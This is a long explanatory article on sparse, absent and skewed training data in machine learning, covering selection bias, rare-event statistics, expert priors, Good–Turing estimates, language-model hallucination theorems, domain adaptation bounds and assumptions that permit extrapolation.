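# Sparse, absent and skewed data in machine learning, and how expert knowledge compensates for each

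## Three ways in which data fail to represent the world

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from examples. A hospital that wants software to recognise a disease can supply thousands of patient records with their diagnoses, without having to describe what the disease looks like. A learning algorithm then adjusts a model until its outputs match the diagnoses. This approach assumes that the examples resemble the cases the model will later be used on. When they don't, even a sound algorithm can produce a model that gives wrong answers.

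Data are *sparse* when an event occurs so rarely that even a large dataset holds few examples of it. They are *absent* when the dataset has no example of a condition that could occur. They are *skewed* when their source favours some people, places or outcomes over others, so that they misrepresent the population of interest. Engineers and scientists try to compensate for each problem with expert knowledge, which here means information from outside the training data, such as physical laws, written rules, curated databases, simulators, census totals and the judgement of specialists.

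In *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI*, Sheth and Thirunarayan (2021) distinguish sparse, absent and skewed data and propose a different use of knowledge for each. Their example of sparse data is rare diseases, where curated knowledge of rare cases would make up for the lack of examples. Their example of absent data is failure modes of autonomous vehicles that have not yet occurred, which engineers would have to specify or simulate. Their example of skewed data is a dataset drawn only from social media, for which they propose a formal description of the bias that an analyst could use to tell whether a given conclusion is warranted.

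Sheth and Thirunarayan draw the distinction in one paragraph of an eleven-page essay in the journal *IT Professional*. The essay makes a broader case about the history of AI, which they divide into three waves, following the US defence research agency DARPA. Hand-written knowledge dominated the first wave, and learning from data displaced it in the second. They argue that reliance on data alone has handicapped AI systems, and that the field should combine neural networks (models made of layers of simple numerical units) with explicit knowledge. They offer no experiments. All three remedies also fit the programme that the essay advocates, which is a good reason to test each one separately.

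### The failures as statements about probability

Let p(x) be the probability that the process behind the data produces a condition x, q(x) the probability of meeting x in use, and n the number of records.

- Data on x are sparse if p(x) is above zero but so low that n × p(x), the expected number of examples, is small.
- They are absent if q(x) is above zero and p(x) is zero.
- They are skewed if p(x) and q(x) are both above zero but differ.

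Sparse data are not necessarily distorted. An event can be rare in the records simply because it is rare in the world. In that case p and q are identical, which the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) classes as "no shift". If the mix of inputs changes but each input still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the survey calls the change covariate shift.

A distribution's *support* is the set of conditions to which it gives probability above zero. (Any exact value of a continuous quantity, such as temperature, has probability zero, so a value belongs to the support if every interval around it, however narrow, has positive probability.) Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, explain what happens when a model is used outside the support of its training data. The data process determines the probability of an outcome given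 x only where x can occur. Elsewhere that probability is arbitrary, because two worlds could match on every record the process will ever produce and still differ completely in what happens at x. Older formulas for a model's error in a new setting included averages over these undefined values, so they could give almost any result. Chen and Xia replace these formulas with a measure that compares each new condition mainly with nearby recorded ones. The measure remains well defined outside the support, but estimating it requires outcomes collected in the new setting.

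Skew has a formula of its own, which Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, derive from Bayes' rule. Let s = 1 mean that a case gets into the dataset. Then

p(x) = q(x) × Pr(s = 1 | x) / Pr(s = 1).

A case's share of the data equals its share of the population multiplied by the ratio of its chance of being included to the average chance. The process that determines which cases are included is called *selection*. Cortes and colleagues assume that the probability of selection, Pr(s = 1 | x), is never zero, because their correction for skew divides by it. If a group has no chance of selection, its data are absent rather than skewed, and there are no records to reweight.

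### What more data would do

The usual response to a weak model is to collect more records. When an event is rare, every additional record helps, but progress is slow and expensive. If an event appears in one record in 100,000, a million records contain about 10 cases. Such a count typically fluctuates by its square root, here about 3.2, so an estimate of the event's rate has a relative error of about 32%. Two million records contain about 20 cases and cut the error to 22%. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 cases, which requires ten million records.

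If a condition lies outside the support, even two billion records will contain no cases of it. The square-root rule gives an error of zero for a count of zero, so a careless analyst would report with complete confidence that the condition never happens.

Skewed data produce a different kind of false confidence, because collecting more of them makes an estimate more precise without correcting its bias. Suppose 30% of people have some trait, and they are three times as likely as everyone else to post on a platform. In every 100 people, the 30 with the trait carry a weight of 90 and the other 70 a weight of 70, so people with the trait make up 90/160 of the accounts, or 56%. The sampling error on that figure is about 0.05 percentage points with a million accounts and half that with four million, but the estimate is still 26 points too high.

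Use of a platform can differ almost threefold between groups. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 US adults, found that about four in ten college graduates reported using Reddit, against 15% of people with a high school diploma or less. Skew can also reverse over time. In 2023, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use X (26% to 20%), but in 2025 Republicans were more likely to use it (24% to 19%). An analyst who used the 2023 figures to correct 2025 data from X for party skew would have pushed the results in the wrong direction.

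### Where the categories run into each other

The definitions are precise because they refer to p, but nobody observes p. An analyst has only a finite set of records, from which sparse, absent and skewed data are hard to tell apart.

Sparse data can easily become absent data when a disease is rare. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, analysed 3,585 diseases in Orphanet, a European reference database, and estimated that 84.5% of them affect fewer than one person per million. At a rate of exactly one in a million, a million patient records contain one case on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. The 84.5% should be treated with some caution because Orphanet had only reports of single cases or families for 2,840 of the diseases, and the team assumed that these fell below one per million. *The estimated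 burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* gives a similar figure, 84% of 3,728 diseases, but it uses the same database, so it is hardly independent support. The 149 most common diseases in the 2019 analysis account for roughly four-fifths of the people affected. A model could therefore work tolerably for most rare-disease patients and still have almost no data on most rare diseases.

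Whether data are absent or only sparse can depend on where they are collected. When a small group founds a population, a gene variant that one founder carried can become common among the descendants. *Pareto-principle in rare disease education* gives such founder effects as one reason why a disease may be more frequent in a specific population. Hospitals in one country may therefore have no cases of a disease that doctors in another country see regularly. The first country then has no data of its own on the disease, but if the two countries pool their records, the data are only sparse. Similarly, a storm outside the range of one region's record may be well within another's.

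A finite sample also cannot show whether something missing from it is rare or impossible. In *Estimating the number of classes*, Mao and Lindsay (2007) proved that, without further assumptions, a sample supports a lower limit on the number of classes in a population but no useful upper limit. Adding many classes, each so rare that the sample would almost certainly miss it, would hardly change the expected records. In one of their applications, 2,586 gene fragments came from 1,825 different genes, of which 1,434 appeared exactly once. Their method estimated a lower bound of 7,392 genes in total.

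A count of zero can also be correct, because some combinations do not occur in the world. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) examines CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled with 312 fine-grained attributes. Some pairings of species and attribute have no examples, and some of those pairings may not exist in nature. Collecting more photographs or generating artificial ones would not help in those cases.

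Low counts are ambiguous in a similar way. Breast cancer datasets contain few men, and *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) attributes this to the actual distribution of the disease, not to missing records. But a clinic that had lost most of its male patients' files could produce the same table. The catalogue's test for bias flags a dataset when the distance between its observed distribution and an expected one passes a set threshold. The expected distribution must come from outside the dataset, so some expert knowledge is necessary even to identify which of the three failures has occurred.

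### A rival classification

*Scarce Data in Intelligent Technical Systems* (Holst and Lohweg, 2022), which covers industrial machines, instead distinguishes six types of incomplete data: undersampled, non-representative, low-dimensional (too few kinds of sensor), sparse, without context (for instance unlabelled) and drifting. It uses "sparse" to mean gaps in the record, as when a sensor fails for an hour. Its "undersampled" is closer to "sparse" in the sense used above, meaning too few examples.

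The larger disagreement concerns their non-representative type, which covers both machine states that the data under-represent and states that the data omit entirely. Holst and Lohweg treat omission as the extreme case of under-representation. This is reasonable for describing a dataset, and the selection formula supports it, since a state is absent when its chance of selection is zero. But it obscures the difference that matters most when choosing a remedy. If the machine keeps running, a fault that appeared five times will probably appear again, whereas a fault that never arises in normal operation will not appear in logs of normal operation, however long they get.

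Their list includes change over time, which the 2021 distinction leaves out. The same input can start to produce different outcomes, so that even records that once covered every condition in the right proportions mislead. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats this as a separate hazard. Its experiments put a method for evaluating predictions through four stress tests. They shift cases into a region where training data are thin, remove every label from one region, add a hidden variable that affects both the outcome and whether anyone observes it, and alter the outcomes in the new setting alone. The first three correspond closely to sparse, absent and skewed data, but the fourth has no counterpart in the scheme of Sheth and Thirunarayan.

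### Forms of expert knowledge and where they enter

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveys ways of combining knowledge with data and sorts them by where the knowledge comes from, what form it takes and where it enters the learning process. The knowledge may come from the natural and social sciences (Newton's laws, for example), from specialists' experience, or from facts that nearly everybody knows. The survey identifies eight common forms: algebraic equations, differential equations, logic rules, simulation results, knowledge graphs (networks that link concepts by named relations), probabilistic relations, invariances such as symmetry under rotation, and direct human feedback. For example, a surgeon's experience that larger tumours go with more affected lymph nodes can be written as a linear inequality.

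There are four points of entry.

| Stage of learning | What knowledge does there | Example from von Rueden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies extra examples or features | Simulated street scenes in different weather and light |
| Model structure | Limits or shapes the models that the algorithm can choose | Image networks built to recognise an object wherever it sits in the picture |
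| Training objective | Penalises models that break a known relation | In a lake, deeper water cannot be less dense than the water above it |
| Final check | Screens the finished model's outputs | Predictions that violate a known constraint, which users discard or flag |

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same routes. Neurosymbolic AI is the current name for the combination of neural networks and formal reasoning that the 2021 essay called for. The paper includes some celebrated systems in this category, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a neural network proposes steps in a mathematical proof and the proof checker Lean verifies them. Under this broad definition, the resurgence of explicit knowledge has clearly happened. This does not show that knowledge makes up for missing data, because checking a proof is a different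 problem from having data on too few patients.

The three remedies of 2021 enter at different stages. Simulated conditions go into the training data. Curated facts about rare diseases can form a knowledge graph, which may supply features or shape the model. A description of bias is harder to place in the taxonomy because it concerns how somebody gathered the data, not how tumours or lakes behave. It can enter the training objective as weights that make some errors count more than others, or serve at the end as grounds for rejecting a conclusion.

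The training objective deserves a closer look, because it shows how knowledge can reach where data do not. Let f be the model, x an input and y its recorded outcome. In the version that von Rueden and colleagues give, the algorithm searches for the f that minimises

λ₁ Σ L(f(x), y) + λ₂ R(f) + λ₃ K(f(x), x).

The first term measures the mismatch with recorded outcomes, the second penalises needless complexity, and the third measures how badly the model violates the known relation. The three λ's weight the terms. The third term does not contain y, so an engineer can enforce the rule about water density at depths and on dates for which nobody took a measurement. If the rule is wrong at those depths, however, there are no recorded outcomes to check it against.

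## What can be inferred from few examples

How much expert knowledge a sparse dataset needs depends on what the data can establish without it. The easiest case to calculate is an event that has not occurred in n independent trials.

### No events in n trials

Suppose the event has the same probability p in every trial. The chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

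(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the analyst can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. Unlike the square-root rule, the rule of three gives a sensible margin of error when the count is zero.

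Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with no deaths. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate as high as about 210 times that of human drivers. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles to show the same for injuries.

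Even a good car can easily fail the test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They also estimate that showing a car is safer than human drivers, when it is in fact 20% safer, takes about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

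These figures assume that the analyst knows nothing about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, objects that nobody would develop such a vehicle without extensive precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. The post accepts that strong claims are still hard to prove this way, and that the answer depends heavily on the initial confidence.

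### Why classifiers neglect rare classes

Most learned systems have to recognise rare events as well as estimate their rate. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a dataset of 303,814 records, each covering one pair of countries in one year since the Second World War. The pair was at war in only 1,042 records, or 0.34%. A program that always answers "peace" is right for 99.66% of the records.

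An algorithm that minimises the number of errors will almost never predict war, even if it has learned a good deal about war. When all errors count equally, the best rule is to predict war only if its probability exceeds 50%, and hardly any pair of countries gets that high. The model may still rank the pairs correctly by risk. The mistake is to treat a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed war is C times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + C). With C = 99, the model should raise an alarm at a probability of 1%.

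Engineers often get the same result by changing the training instead of the threshold. Giving each rare case a weight of 99 multiplies the model's learned odds by 99, so a true probability of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) comes out as 50%. Copying each rare case until it appears 99 times has the same effect, as does discarding 98 of every 99 common cases, though discarding loses the information in those records. If the model is flexible enough to fit the probabilities well, all three methods lead to much the same decisions as a lower threshold. A simpler model has to fit some cases badly, and weights can make it fit the rare ones better.

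Copying rare cases adds no information, because the enlarged dataset can be computed from the original. Software that treats ten cases copied 100 times as 1,000 independent cases will report a relative error of about 3% on the event's rate, when the real figure is still 32%. The model's outputs also stop being probabilities. A doctor who reads "50%" for a patient whose risk is 1% will be badly misled unless somebody corrects the output by dividing the odds by 99. Some methods instead create artificial cases that lie between recorded ones, which adds the assumption that whatever lies between two rare cases belongs to the same class. The records do not justify that assumption, but a specialist may have good grounds for it.

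*A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) reviews such methods across 73 datasets. Sheth also co-wrote the 2021 essay. The survey grades datasets by their share of events, from "extremely rare" (up to 1%) to "frequently rare" (over 10%), and suggests that rarer grades need more sophisticated methods. But the share is a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from a dataset. The war data are "extremely rare" by this grading but contain over a thousand wars. A file of 100 patients with eight cases of a disease would be "moderately rare", yet it supports far weaker conclusions.

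### Estimating the probability of a rare event

Logistic regression is the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. It gives a case with characteristics x the probability

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−xβ)),

where the coefficients β come from the data. King and Zeng show that the usual way of fitting this model makes rare events look rarer than they are, even with thousands of records. They identify two errors, which push in the same direction. The fitted coefficients are biased, and analysts then compute probabilities as if those coefficients were exact. An example shows why the latter matters. Suppose the best estimate of xβ is −6, with a standard error of 1. Putting −6 into the formula gives a probability of 0.25%. But at low probabilities the curve bends upwards, so an error of +1 raises π by more than an error of −1 lowers it. Averaging over the uncertainty gives about 0.40%.

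King and Zeng also show that events are more informative than non-events. Each record adds to the precision of β in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is its predicted probability, so a record with a probability of 5% adds nearly 50 times as much as one with 0.1%. If the model has any explanatory power, events will mostly have the higher values. Researchers can therefore collect every war and a small random sample of the pairs of countries at peace. King and Zeng estimate that this can save as much as 99% of the variable costs of data collection.

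If an analyst kept all 1,042 wars but only one in every 100 peaceful records, about 3,000 peaceful records would remain. The standard error for the estimated effect of a weak factor would grow by only about 16%. The odds of war in the reduced dataset would be 100 times too high for every kind of pair, but the analyst can correct this by subtracting ln 100, about 4.6, from the model's constant term. The correction requires knowing how common war is overall, which the analyst can learn from a historian's list of all wars but not from the reduced dataset.

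The saving disappears if the events and non-events come from different sources. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans. Besides having cancer, the patients sought care and found the right specialist, so the study would confuse the causes of cancer with the causes of diagnosis. A careless remedy for sparse data can therefore produce skewed data. Comparing the patients with healthy people who took the same test avoids this problem, but the conclusions then apply only to people who would take the test.

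When there are very few events, maximum likelihood, the usual method for fitting a logistic regression, can fail. If every recorded event lies above some value of a predictor and every non-event lies below it, the best-fitting coefficient is infinite. Statistical Horizons' *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* recommends penalised likelihood, which keeps the coefficients finite by penalising extreme values and takes almost no extra computing time. The penalty acts as a mild prior, but no subject expert has to supply it.

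### How an expert's prior helps and harms

A *prior* is a probability distribution that states what somebody believes about a quantity before seeing the data. For an unknown rate, a convenient choice is the Beta(a, b) distribution, which carries roughly the weight of a past record with a events and b non-events. Its average is a/(a + b). After k events in n new trials, the estimate becomes

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

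Suppose an engineer believes that a pump develops a certain fault in about one run in 1,000, and expresses this as a Beta(2, 1998) prior. The pump then completes 500 runs without the fault. The data alone give an estimate of zero and a 95% upper limit of 0.6%. With the prior, the estimate is 2/2,500, or 0.08%, and the upper limit falls to about 0.19%. If the engineer is right, the prior has greatly improved the inference.

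Now suppose the fault appears five times in the 500 runs. The data alone give an estimate of 1%, but the prior lowers it to 7/2,500, or 0.28%. If the true rate is 1%, the engineer's opinion has made the estimate less than a third of what it should be. More runs will eventually correct it, but it typically takes about 16,000 to bring the estimate within a tenth of the true rate.

Under the engineer's prior, five or more faults in 500 runs had a probability of only about 0.16%, so the analyst is warned that either the prior is wrong or something unusual has happened. The analyst would get no such warning from 500 runs without a fault. Even if the true rate were 0.5%, five times what the engineer believes, that result would occur 8% of the time. The prior has the most influence when events are fewest, which is also when the data are least able to expose a bad prior.

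An estimate made without an expert still requires a prior. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally plausible. After 500 runs without a fault, it gives an estimate of 1/502, or 0.2%, which is two and a half times the engineer's figure. If an expert gives an event a prior probability of exactly zero, no number of observed events can raise the estimate.

The same arithmetic applies to the driverless car. If the engineering evidence should count as much as 200 million miles driven without a death, the fleet has to drive only another 75 million. But the 200 million figure comes from judgement and not from driving, so the claim of safety rests largely on that judgement.

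Under the Beta formula, the expert's weight falls as the total number of trials grows. *Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models* (Park, Megahed and colleagues, 2023) instead varies the weight from case to case. Its main example is a model that predicts whether a technology company will win a contract at a given price. The model was right over 90% of the time on deals held back from training. But there were hardly any past deals at high prices, and there the predicted chance of winning fluctuated or even rose with price, while sales staff were sure that a higher price lowers it. Park and colleagues train a second network to estimate how well the past deals represent each new one, and give more weight to the sales staff's rule where representation is poor. The combined predictions came much closer to the staff's judgement with little loss of accuracy. This is a sensible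 place to use expertise, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main measure rewards agreement with the experts as well as accuracy. A method that gives more weight to experts will therefore tend to score well even where they are mistaken.

### The probability of something new

A maintenance department may also want to know how likely the next fault report is to show a type of fault it has never seen. The total probability of all the types missing from a sample is called the *missing mass*. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of types that appear exactly once divided by the number of records. If 200 fault types appear exactly once in 10,000 reports, the chance that the next report shows a new type is about 2%.

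This works because a report picked at random from the 10,000 can stand in for the next one to arrive. It would be new to the department only if its type appeared nowhere else in the file, which is true of exactly 200 reports. So a department with only the other 9,999 reports would find the next one new 2% of the time. The average error from using 10,000 reports in place of 9,999 is at most one in 10,000.

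By the rule of three, any particular fault type missing from the same file has a rate below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But together, the missing types account for about one report in 50.

Good–Turing estimates the total probability of the missing types, not their number. Mao and Lindsay proved that a sample gives no useful upper limit on the number of types, so the 2% could consist of 50 types or 50,000. For their gene fragments, the Good–Turing estimate gives about a 55% chance that the next fragment comes from a new gene. Good–Turing also assumes that the next record comes from the same process as the others, so the 2% excludes any fault that cannot occur under the conditions in which the department collected its reports, however likely that fault is elsewhere.

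### Facts that appear once in a language model's training

A language model fits a probability distribution to a huge collection of documents, in which many facts appear only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the Good–Turing idea to link these facts to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models produce. An earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) made the same link but left out users' questions and the option of answering "I don't know".

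The 2025 theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible ones, independently of every other question. The training data contain no errors, and each example gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples and s the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by N. Let m be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. Then, with at least 99% probability,

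error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration over the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m. It is the gap between how often the model produces an answer from this set and how often such an answer occurs in the distribution the training data came from.

The proof turns producing answers into a task of sorting statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods. A statement is labelled true if the model gives it a probability above 1/m. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate is at least about twice the rate of sorting mistakes, less the small corrections. For a birthday that never appeared in training, the model has no basis for telling the true date from the 364 false ones. By Good–Turing, such questions make up about a share s of all those that call for an answer. The sorting is therefore wrong for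 about s/2 of the statements, so the model's error rate is at least about s.

Kalai and colleagues give an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. The formula's smaller terms matter unless the dataset is large. For a perfectly calibrated model, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with a million, and it guarantees nothing with 10,000. The lower bound cannot be much higher in general, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient, calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to s.

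The theorem applies mainly to base models, which have only been fitted to text, because it requires calibration. For these models δ tends to be small, since fitting could otherwise improve the score by rescaling the probabilities. Later training can undo this calibration. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated whenever the training data usually give an answer. *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary by OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors worked, therefore states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

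Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that, in the 2023 setting, any model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing such statements. Like the original theorem, their proof relies on the strong assumption that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

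That assumption is hard to defend outside birthdays and similar trivia. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that it leaves a model almost no room to say anything both new and true. Science has structure, which makes some untested claims far more plausible than others. They add a set of candidate statements whose probability of being true, given the data, lies between two limits. If every candidate has a 50% chance, a model that draws on them can expect as many discoveries as falsehoods. In experiments with chemical formulas and DNA sequences, they varied the share of facts that appeared once in training, and models trained with a larger share recovered more correct answers from after their knowledge cutoff. So a larger share of such facts, which raises the minimum error rate when facts are arbitrary,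 can go with more discoveries when facts follow a pattern.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2023 version directly. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records at a time and controlled how often each record was repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from zero to 100%, the share of false output rose from about zero to about 50%. The slope varied between models, so they treat the formula as a qualitative guide. They then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The repeats added no new facts, just as copying cases of a rare disease adds no new patients, but they made the model overconfident about statements it had seen, which left less probability for invented ones.

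Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good data can make hallucinations arbitrarily improbable. They are responding to other impossibility results, from the theory of computation, and their proof is compatible with the theorem on facts seen once. If documents keep repeating a fixed set of facts, the share seen only once shrinks towards zero, but facts about obscure people and rare diseases may never be repeated.

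Outside knowledge can fill some of these gaps, for instance if the model looks up a birthday in a reference work, though how well this works on obscure facts needs to be tested. Kalai and colleagues warn that when a search finds nothing, the model must still choose between guessing and abstaining, and that most tests favour guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one earns one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

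## What can be inferred about conditions that were never observed

A language model that has never seen someone's birthday may find it in a larger collection of text. A larger sample does not help with a condition that the source of the data never produces. Consider the functions

y = x and y = x + c × max(0, x − 1),

where c is any number. They agree at every x between 0 and 1, because max(0, x − 1) is zero there, but at x = 2 they differ by c. Suppose x is the load on a machine part and y is how far the part bends, and engineers have tested only loads from 0 to 1. Ten billion more tests in that range would not tell them which function is right. Whatever they predict for a load of 2, the error under one of the functions will be at least half the size of c. A single accurate test at a load of 2 would reveal c.

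### Guarantees when training and use do not overlap

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general result that no method learning only from its training source can guarantee low error in a region that source never reaches, if nothing constrains the outcomes there.

Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one setting should work in another. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a simple version of the resulting guarantee. With high probability, the error rate in use is at most

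E + 2C√(V/n) + D + d.

E is the lowest error rate of any permitted classifier in the training setting, V measures how flexible the permitted classifiers are, n is the number of records and C is a constant. D is the average difference between the correct labels in the two settings, and d is the largest difference between an event's probabilities in the two settings. Only the term containing n shrinks as records accumulate. If the supports do not overlap, d equals 1, because the event "x lies in the training support" is certain in training and impossible in use. The formula then gives no guarantee, because it allows an error rate of 100%.

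A refined version replaces d with a discrepancy that depends on the permitted classifiers. It compares how often two of them disagree in training and in use, and takes the largest difference for any pair. The discrepancy can be small even when the training data and the data in use do not overlap. Suppose every permitted classifier judges fruit by colour alone, and the fruit in use has the same mix of colours as the training fruit but is larger than any of it. The discrepancy is zero because the permitted classifiers encode the knowledge that size is irrelevant. But the bound also includes the combined error, across both settings, of the best single classifier. If size does matter, that error may be large, and the training records cannot reveal it.

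*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a model may fail to transfer to a new setting even if the same input always leads to the same outcome in both settings. This remains true if the inputs in the two settings are also similar, or if some classifier would do well in both. The paper also shows that reweighting the training records to resemble the new setting can greatly improve the results on one task and badly damage them on another, even when the two tasks have indistinguishable input data.

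These theorems apply when the learner has no labelled examples from the new setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the situation can be drastically different when some are available. Unlabelled examples can help too. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also prove that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled. This is useful to a hospital that has thousands of undiagnosed scans from a new machine, but not for a condition that has never arisen, because there are no inputs from it.

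### Assumptions that allow extrapolation

Learning algorithms make predictions outside the support anyway, and *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2025) describes how common types behave there. Tree-based methods typically reuse the nearest recorded outcomes, so after training on y = x between 0 and 1, they would predict about 1 at x = 2, while linear regression would predict 2. Neural networks that fit the records almost perfectly can give very different answers beyond them.

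To measure how tightly an assumption constrains predictions outside the data, Shen and Meinshausen find the largest disagreement, at a distance δ outside the support (the region the data cover), between any two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree on the support. For straight lines, the disagreement is zero. For functions whose slope stays between −L and L, it can reach 2Lδ. For functions that never decrease, it has no limit. If the records lie exactly on y = x between 0 and 1, the possible values at x = 2 are as follows.

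| What the analyst knows about the function | Possible values at x = 2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number |
| It never decreases | 1 or more |
| Its slope is between −3 and 3 | −2 to 4 |
| Its slope is between 0 and 3 | 1 to 4 |
| It is a straight line | 2 |

Shen and Meinshausen's own method, engression, assumes that noise η disturbs the input, so that y = g(x + η), whereas most models add it to the outcome, so that y = g(x) + η. Under engression's assumption, records taken at x = 1 include values of g at other inputs, such as 1.3. If g is increasing, the 90th percentile of y at x = 1 is g(1 + q), where q is the 90th percentile of η. A method that fits the whole distribution of outcomes can use this information, whereas one that fits only the average discards it.

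They prove that with unlimited data the method recovers g up to the largest recorded x plus the largest noise value, so more noise allows extrapolation further out. The theorem requires g to be curved and strictly increasing or decreasing, and the noise to be symmetric and independent of x. If the noise affects the outcome instead of the input, the records generally contain no such information about g beyond their range.

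Shen and Meinshausen also ran 59 prediction tasks on real data, cutting each dataset at five points and training on one side of the cut at a time, which gave 590 tests. Engression had more than double the squared error of the best method in 3% of the tests, against 11% for linear regression and 25% for neural networks trained to minimise squared error. Linear regression's fairly good result suggests that many of the held-out portions were not very different from the training data, whereas a new kind of failure may differ much more.

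Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that slopes outside the support are no more extreme than those within it. Suppose the recorded slopes range from 0.5 to 2, and y = 1 at x = 1. Then y must be between 1.5 and 3 at x = 2. The midpoint, 2.25, is the prediction with the smallest worst-case error. The interval widens where the records constrain y less, which warns users that the prediction is less certain.

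The warning depends on the assumption. If all the records lie on y = x, every recorded slope is 1, and the upper and lower limits meet at 2. If the true function has the bend and c = 3, the real value is 5, but the method gives a zero-width interval at 2.

Pfister and Bühlmann tested their method on real data by predicting the leaf mass of trees from crown area and the age of abalone, a type of shellfish, from body measurements. They repeatedly left out a range of crown areas or shell lengths and predicted the omitted cases. Standard prediction intervals, which should have contained 80% of the outcomes, contained too few in some ranges. The new intervals avoided this but were somewhat too wide. Pfister and Bühlmann take this as evidence that their assumption holds for these datasets, but accept that guarantees for extrapolation "must rely on uncheckable conditions".

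More data from the same source does help under a strong enough assumption. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies holomorphic functions, which equal a power series around every point and often arise in physical equations. The values of such a function on an interval determine it wherever it remains holomorphic. This rules out the function with the bend, unless c is zero. Ordinary smoothness would not be enough, because adding c × e^(−1/(x − 1)) for x above 1 also leaves the records unchanged and creates no bend.

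Adcock and colleagues prove that, for certain holomorphic functions of many variables, the error beyond the training range shrinks towards zero as more accurate data is added. How far beyond the range this holds depends on how smooth the function is. They trained neural networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on the equations of fluid flow, and errors outside the training distribution fell as the data grew, although more slowly than those inside. The theorem would not apply to a material that suddenly cracks above a certain load, because the function describing it would not be holomorphic there.

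### Physical laws and shape constraints

A physical law can reduce what must be learned from a whole curve to a single number. On a level road, the braking distance of a car is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. If a car stops from 50 km/h in 14 metres, it will need 56 metres to stop from 100 km/h, even if nobody has tested it at that speed.

Knowing the curve's shape supports weaker conclusions. Someone who knows only that braking distance never falls as speed increases can conclude that the car needs at least 14 metres to stop. If they also know that each extra km/h adds at least as much distance as the one before, the minimum rises to 28 metres. Neither fact gives a maximum, which a driver needs to know.

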